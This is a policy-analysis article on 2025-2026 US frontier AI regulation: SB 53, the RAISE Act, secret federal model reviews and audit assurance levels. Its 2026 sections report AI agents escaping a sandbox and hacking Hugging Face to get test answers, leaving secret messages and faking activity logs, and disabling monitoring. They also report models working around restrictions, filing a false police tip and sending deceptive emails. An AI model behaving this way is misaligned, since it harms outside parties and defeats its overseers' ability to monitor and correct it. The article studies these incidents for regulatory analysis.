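| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
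| Supervision | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 72-hour deadline will matter less than it appears to, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. The June bill had covered the theft or escape of a model's weights even when nobody was hurt, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

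The new office could matter more. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it, renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Because the office can write rules, it may be able to specify what "in detail" means, which would give developers less reason to be vague. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over frameworks.

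### How the audits disappeared

New York's bill originally had the strongest audit requirement. The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor would have examined the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. The bill also required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

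Both provisions were gone from the version that passed on 12 June. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists amended prints on 3 and 9 June but gives no reasons for the changes. The Senate sponsor's press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mentions millions of dollars of lobbying by big technology companies. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but the release doesn't connect the lobbying to the audit.

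A month later, California's Assembly committee added an audit requirement to SB 53, partly because it mistakenly believed New York had just passed one. In its July analysis, the committee called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. The analysis links to the 3 June version of New York's bill, so New York probably dropped its audit requirement in the last days before the vote and the committee missed the change.

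California's more modest version would have required an auditor to check each year, from 2030, whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol. The Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, and the public only anonymised information aggregated across companies. The audit team would have had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

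| Version | Outside audit | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Every year | Yes | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, introduced March 2025 | Every year, with a public report | Yes | 5% of the cost of training compute, then 15% |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | None | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
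| SB 53, committee version, July 2025 | Every year from 2030 | No | $1 million, then $10 million, for the gravest violations |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | None | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | None | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main argument against the audit was that hardly anyone was ready to perform it. Commenters on the working group's draft report had cited a shortage of established evaluators, a lack of standards and difficulty getting access to models. The committee answered that government often has to create demand before a useful market can grow, and that 2030 left four years for this one to develop. It also argued that accountability should not wait for a disaster.

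The committee repeated a less convincing argument from the working group, which had suggested that independent scrutiny of oil companies' early climate research might have led to better policy. For that to happen, reviewers would have had to examine and publish the research itself. An auditor who checked whether a company had followed its own protocol and sent the state a confidential summary might have left the research unpublished.

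By September the audit clause was gone. The committee's second analysis lists its removal first among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't name the objectors or give their reasons. The letters it quotes do little to explain the removal, because business groups wrote the July letter before the committee added the audit and the September letter after the clause was removed. Both letters focus on other matters, such as size thresholds, trade secrets, reporting deadlines and penalties.

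The July version capped fines for unknowing, low-risk violations at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to correct them. The final law cut the maximum fine for the most serious repeat violations from $10 million to $1 million, but it also dropped the lower penalty tiers and the 30-day grace period. The business groups then complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

The auditing field was immature, which was a good reason to delay audits, but the 2030 start date already allowed for that. Removing the audit requirement needed another reason, such as cost, confidentiality or doubt that a compliance audit would reveal much about safety. Legislators may have had such a reason, or they may have dropped the requirement to get the governor's signature. Illinois took up mandatory audits again in 2026.

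## 2026: What the first year of required disclosure showed

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Over the next eleven months the largest developers published frameworks, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. The incident rules got their first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack.

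### What companies published

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or expanded frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests the legal duties prompted at least some of this work. The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

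In its framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model then gets a tier from one to three for each risk. The EU code lists the same four risks, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both jurisdictions.

Readers can compare which risks companies consider. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting results on two common tests of research and programming skill as standard practice for new frontier models, so readers can compare some capability scores too. But nobody can say how OpenAI's second tier relates to a threshold in Anthropic's framework, because each company defines its own levels.

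The latest broad measure of company disclosure predates the law. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclosed about themselves and one flagship model each. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of the fall may be because the researchers added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

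The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

These scores are an imperfect baseline for judging SB 53. The index also covers training data and environmental impact, which the law leaves out, so a company could comply fully and still score badly. Comparing only the disclosures that the law requires would be more useful. In 2025, for example, the index reported that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or how it reduced them, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish both.

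### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, the Midas Project made an allegation that outsiders could check more easily. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control.

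OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. Neither description explains the missing tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, in their transparency reports, the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and it lists loss of control as one of three routes to catastrophe. If the law covered these models, OpenAI either skipped an assessment it had promised or left the summary out of its report. This holds even if OpenAI promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them.

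The law might not have covered the three releases. OpenAI would not have owed a transparency report for any model it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI did not make this argument in its reported reply, and outsiders cannot check the compute figures. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is roughly what happened. A small nonprofit compared two sets of public documents, a method that can reveal a missing section but not a badly run test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had tried to add audits to SB 53, told an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying",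 according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Strong models below the compute threshold

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, however capable they are.

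Anthropic can still be a frontier developer. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". One large training run is enough, and the quoted wording doesn't end that status if the company goes back to smaller runs. But most of the duties apply only to particular models.

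| Duty under SB 53 | What it attaches to | Does it reach a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's "frontier models" | No, unless the company chooses to include it |
| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Summaries of internal risk | Internal use of "its frontier models" | No |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving a frontier model | No |
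| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees of a frontier developer | Only for reports that the company has violated the act |

The whistleblower rule protects warnings about dangers from a catastrophic risk only if they involve frontier models, because the law defines that risk in terms of those models. An employee who warned that a smaller model could help make a weapon would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

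Suppose Tarn has one model above the threshold and then trains a better one from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations. Tarn doesn't have to produce a transparency report for the new model. If Tarn had instead built it by training the older model further, the original run would count and all the duties would apply. Tarn could also train the new model on the old model's answers, which is a common way to make a small model stronger. The statute doesn't mention the computing used to generate those answers.

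Legislators wrote in the findings, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller developers or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. They did not mention that a leading developer might advance the frontier with less compute.

The gap may be hard to notice for now, because developers often publish system cards regardless of what the law requires. But a company could publish less about these models without violating SB 53. Even if its framework promises to assess every new model, a court might decline to enforce that promise for a smaller model, because SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models" (bill text reproduced by GovBuddy).

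### Why the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the company had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

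The breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply was a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition of that category in July:

- **Deception** was uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The exception for tests** probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception.
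- **Materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited financial damage and was a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

They concluded that the law "arguably" did not require a report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) state without qualification in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. State officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold".

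The case for reporting grew stronger in late August, when outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. It is still unclear whether the incident showed enough catastrophic risk to require a report. One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating a cyberattack without human direction is the kind of evidence the legislature had in mind, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks. On the other hand, as Arnold and Llerena point out, almost every improvement in a model's hacking skill increases that risk to some extent, and the law requires the risk to increase "materially".

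Under this wording, a company also has to decide whether an incident shows increased risk before it files a report, although the report is supposed to help the state decide that. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports of a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capabilities and failures of safeguards. Companies could combine minor events in periodic reports and send the details of serious ones after dealing with the emergency.

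The emergency office's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair objection to a very broad duty, because an office that received thousands of trivial reports could miss the important one. It is a reason to sort incidents by seriousness, but this breach would rank high on almost any scale. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report little more than a date and a short description, probably less than it published anyway.

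OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Its proposed trigger was conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. As worded, this would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an attack on the developer's own systems, which could be an early sign that the company is losing control of its models.

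### What companies disclosed by choice

Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. They had happened months earlier and were possible because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public knows about the incidents at both companies only because the companies disclosed them. That is slightly overstated for the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face announced first, although OpenAI revealed its own role. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification.

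Anthropic went further in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

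A false tip that the site marked as spam falls far below SB 53's threshold. Anthropic's report is still useful because it shows the same behavior across several settings, and a more capable model that worked around restrictions could do much more damage. It also shows how slow voluntary disclosure can be. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

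Voluntary disclosure also left things out. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. Some cases may have been trivial, but the public knows the details of only a few. Companies have a reason to stay quiet, since those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as Arnold and Llerena note.

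### California sues under older laws

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A group of 15 states also demanded information about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

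California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, but some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It may have chosen the other laws for their remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 offers penalties of at most $1 million per violation.

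OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the breach and to its cooperation with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state's account is correct, even its subpoenas produced less information than a well-designed reporting duty should provide routinely.

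### Models in use inside the companies

SB 53 requires developers to submit "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. The page links to a portal where developers submit these summaries confidentially. The summaries may be the most valuable documents the law requires, because companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

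The word "any" may create a loophole. A company that carries out no new assessment may have nothing to summarise, and one that does a superficial assessment can just summarise that. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the framework to cover risks from internal use, but it sets no minimum for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously.

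Nor does the law specify what the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of the company's internal model use that runs on them |
| Use | The tasks they perform; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews |
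| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

The question about testing the monitors looks particularly well chosen. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A good summary would have included that weakness, but the summaries sent to the state are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any did.

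Some of the proposed figures would also be comparable between companies. If one developer had an expert review 90% of the changes to its training systems and another only 10%, a regulator would know to examine the second developer first. The benchmark scores that Charnock and colleagues suggest may be less informative because, as they acknowledge, the strongest models may be approaching the maximum score.

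Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about disclosure. Details of how they use models could reveal research plans to competitors, and details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish short summaries and give the sensitive material to regulators or trusted reviewers. They concede that a company's reputation could still suffer if a regulator dislikes what it reads. That risk seems acceptable, since a regulator can't correct bad practices it never learns about.

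Confidentiality is a problem when it keeps information from officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws limit what agencies can share about internal use. A state emergency office may have little expertise in judging whether a model threatens national security, and the federal agencies with that expertise may never see the summary.

### What California has still to settle

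*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It appeared in November, more than a year after the law passed, and still treats basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Singer and colleagues support the law, which they call "a critical first step", but write that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

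They defend SB 53 on the grounds that it produces evidence for later policy. So far the public has seen little sign that it does this for incidents. The public learned about the most important incidents of 2026 from a victim, journalists, the companies and a lawsuit. Officials may have learned more from confidential filings, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the report and had also co-led the working group behind the "trust but verify" approach, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, another contributor, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. Dean Ball, who advised on the report but was not an author, is now at OpenAI. According to the report, all three did their work on it before moving. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have a direct interest in some of the choices it discusses, especially how much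 detail a framework must contain.

The emergency office's annual reports on incidents begin in 2027. California's law requires the office to send them to the Legislature and the Governor, but to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the office interprets the law as it did for the Hugging Face breach, its first report will not include that breach.

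## June–September 2026: The US government reviews models without publishing its rules

California's law relies on what developers write about their own models, but the federal government could test models itself, and in 2026 it reviewed several before release. President Trump ordered officials on 2 June to design a voluntary system for such reviews. They finished it by 1 August and briefed a group of companies, but the White House refused to publish it.

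### The testing unit in the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes it as the federal government's main AI testing unit. CAISI evaluates frontier models with their developers before release, and its reports were among the few public accounts of a new model's abilities that the developer had not written. By late May 2026, it had voluntary testing agreements with five laboratories, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

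On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause these reports while the government put Trump's new order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies a pause.

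Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order's text partly supports their complaint. It never mentions CAISI, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count, and limits the Commerce Department to a consulting role.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The White House has not confirmed that they called. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

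The draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both texts, which Lennett quotes, made the review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so The Next Web misdescribed the draft when it reported that a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, so they may have considered binding review before writing the draft.

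The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Many news stories suggest that the period comes before public release. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners get early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get the same model.

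The American maximum of 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days that the European code recommends as a minimum for outside evaluators in most cases. The American review is also narrower, because the order directs officials to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Under that wording, a model that was poor at hacking would not be a "covered frontier model" even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

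### The government restricts two Anthropic models

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers over releases. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. They also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

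OpenAI and Google may have cooperated willingly, as OpenAI had done since 2024. But after June any developer could see that the government was able to keep a model from customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". His description goes further than the evidence, since nobody has shown that the government would block a model because its developer declined a review. Still, a review is hard to call fully voluntary when a developer cannot tell what will happen if it refuses.

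### What is known of the framework

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended a White House briefing by officials on 4 August. Forlini cites unnamed sources who say that smaller companies also attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who says that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be true if the meeting had several sessions.

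Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing, which compares versions of a product, without government interference while they develop a model. The White House reportedly agreed.

Most other details of the framework come from Nolan, who relied on unnamed sources and other press reports, but the order itself specifies a few.

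| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability, as the NSA director determines | Order |
| Are there other conditions? | The model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk; officials have not clearly defined the last two | Unnamed sources and press reports |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Order |
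| Which version do developers submit? | One as close to launch as possible | Press reports |
| Who reviews it? | Various administration officials, not a single agency | Press reports |
| How do they protect it? | A high-security environment, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Press reports |
| What if they find a serious danger? | The order sets no consequence | Order |

Reviewing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to learn what customers and attackers will get, but it comes too late to catch problems from the company's own earlier use of the model. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. Restricting employees' access during the review would reduce the risk from internal use for a month at most.

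The framework seems to exclude open-weight models. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Nolan describes as Washington's greatest worry, although a voluntary review would probably not have included them anyway.

### Reasons to keep the rules secret

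The White House did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the most plausible reason, which is that adversaries could learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

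Confidentiality may also help the government get developers to cooperate. Developers have to hand over unreleased products and discuss which customers should get them first, and they would be more reluctant to do so if competitors could later read the correspondence.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions, thresholds and customer lists, but much weaker reasons to withhold the procedure. An attacker would gain little from knowing who conducts a review or how long it takes. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework. The European Commission has published its own procedure for evaluating models, including how much access it can demand, without publishing its tests.

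### Reasons to publish them

Suppose nobody invited Tarn to the August briefing, and its new model is very good at finding software flaws. Under the order, Tarn can ask the government whether the model is covered. But it cannot plan a launch, because it doesn't know which version to submit, whether its engineers must stop using the model during the review, or what a bad result would mean. A rival that attended could prepare for all of this. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that companies left out might not volunteer for review, which would also defeat the government's purpose.

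The public cannot tell whether the reviews are sound. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, objects that outsiders can't assess the quality of the benchmarks or find out who helped shape the framework. If CAISI's reports are still on hold, the government is withholding the results as well as the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian regulator, argues that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

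The most serious objection is that officials could treat companies differently and nobody could prove it. The legal group Protect Democracy makes this argument in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, citing the administration's record of rewarding some companies and punishing others. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge has since ruled that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, not because of a credible threat.

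Anthropic also made the two models that the government restricted in June. This doesn't show that the restrictions were retaliation, and officials had good reason to worry about how attackers could use Mythos. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it would have restricted a rival's equally capable model.

### A letter, a lawsuit and sixty withheld pages

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The Next Web lists Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute among the signatories from the right, and Free Press and Public Citizen among those from the left. These groups disagree about how much regulation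 AI needs, but they agreed that the government should share the parameters of its reviews. They did not answer the argument that publication could help adversaries.

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first release came two weeks later and ran to 132 pages, with almost everything of substance redacted. It showed little beyond the fact that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

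Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. In its 30 October reply, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

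The index of withheld records lists the framework as seven pages long and dated 31 July. It also lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government was therefore clearing partners five weeks before it finished the rules. The only record it identified on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

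Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

### Anthropic withholds a model from Britain

On 9 September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, so if they stop submitting models, it has to rely on public versions and whatever the US government chooses to share.

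The public would also lose out, because the institute publishes findings that embarrass developers. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks. According to Nolan, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the results do not show how the models would behave for ordinary customers.

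Semafor's short report gives no reason from Anthropic for declining. It says Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" the same day to a different institute, which had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore open to some outside review, but a reviewer that a company selects is a poor substitute for a government body that may reach unwelcome conclusions.

The American framework might explain Anthropic's decision. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, the framework's secrecy leaves open whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic may have had little choice if it does, but otherwise the decision was the company's own and it ought to explain it. British officials may be unable to tell which is true without seeing the framework.

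### A published accord on audits

The White House was more open about its next agreement with the companies, and Trump posted the text online. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

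The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, so one could meet the December date just by signing a contract.

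## 2026: What an audit needs to be informative

Six companies promised in the September accord to hire independent auditors, but an audit could mean three weeks of questioning a finished model or years of access to the whole company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for telling such audits apart. In November, Goyal and colleagues published experiments on how much an auditor gains from seeing further inside a model, and found that the gain depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know.

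### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broader changes, such as the gradual loss of skills across society, because these are hard to link to one company's conduct. For each risk, auditors would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

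Safety auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would include hardware because records of what the chips were doing can expose a training run that the company never mentioned.

The paper's main argument for auditing a whole company is that an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the danger. Suppose an auditor tests Tarn's public chatbot and finds that it refuses every dangerous request about biology. That finding could be accurate even if Tarn's engineers are using a stronger model without safeguards. Tarn might also connect the chatbot to a new tool the following week, which changes what it can do. A user might split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, or a thief might copy the weights from a badly guarded training cluster and run the model without safeguards.

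Because products change often, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. The conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the parts that change fastest. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

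Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if companies adopted its proposals. These authors also know better than most people what evaluators currently get to see.

### Four levels of assurance

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

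| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with chains of thought and logits; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records, safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
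| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All internals of every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
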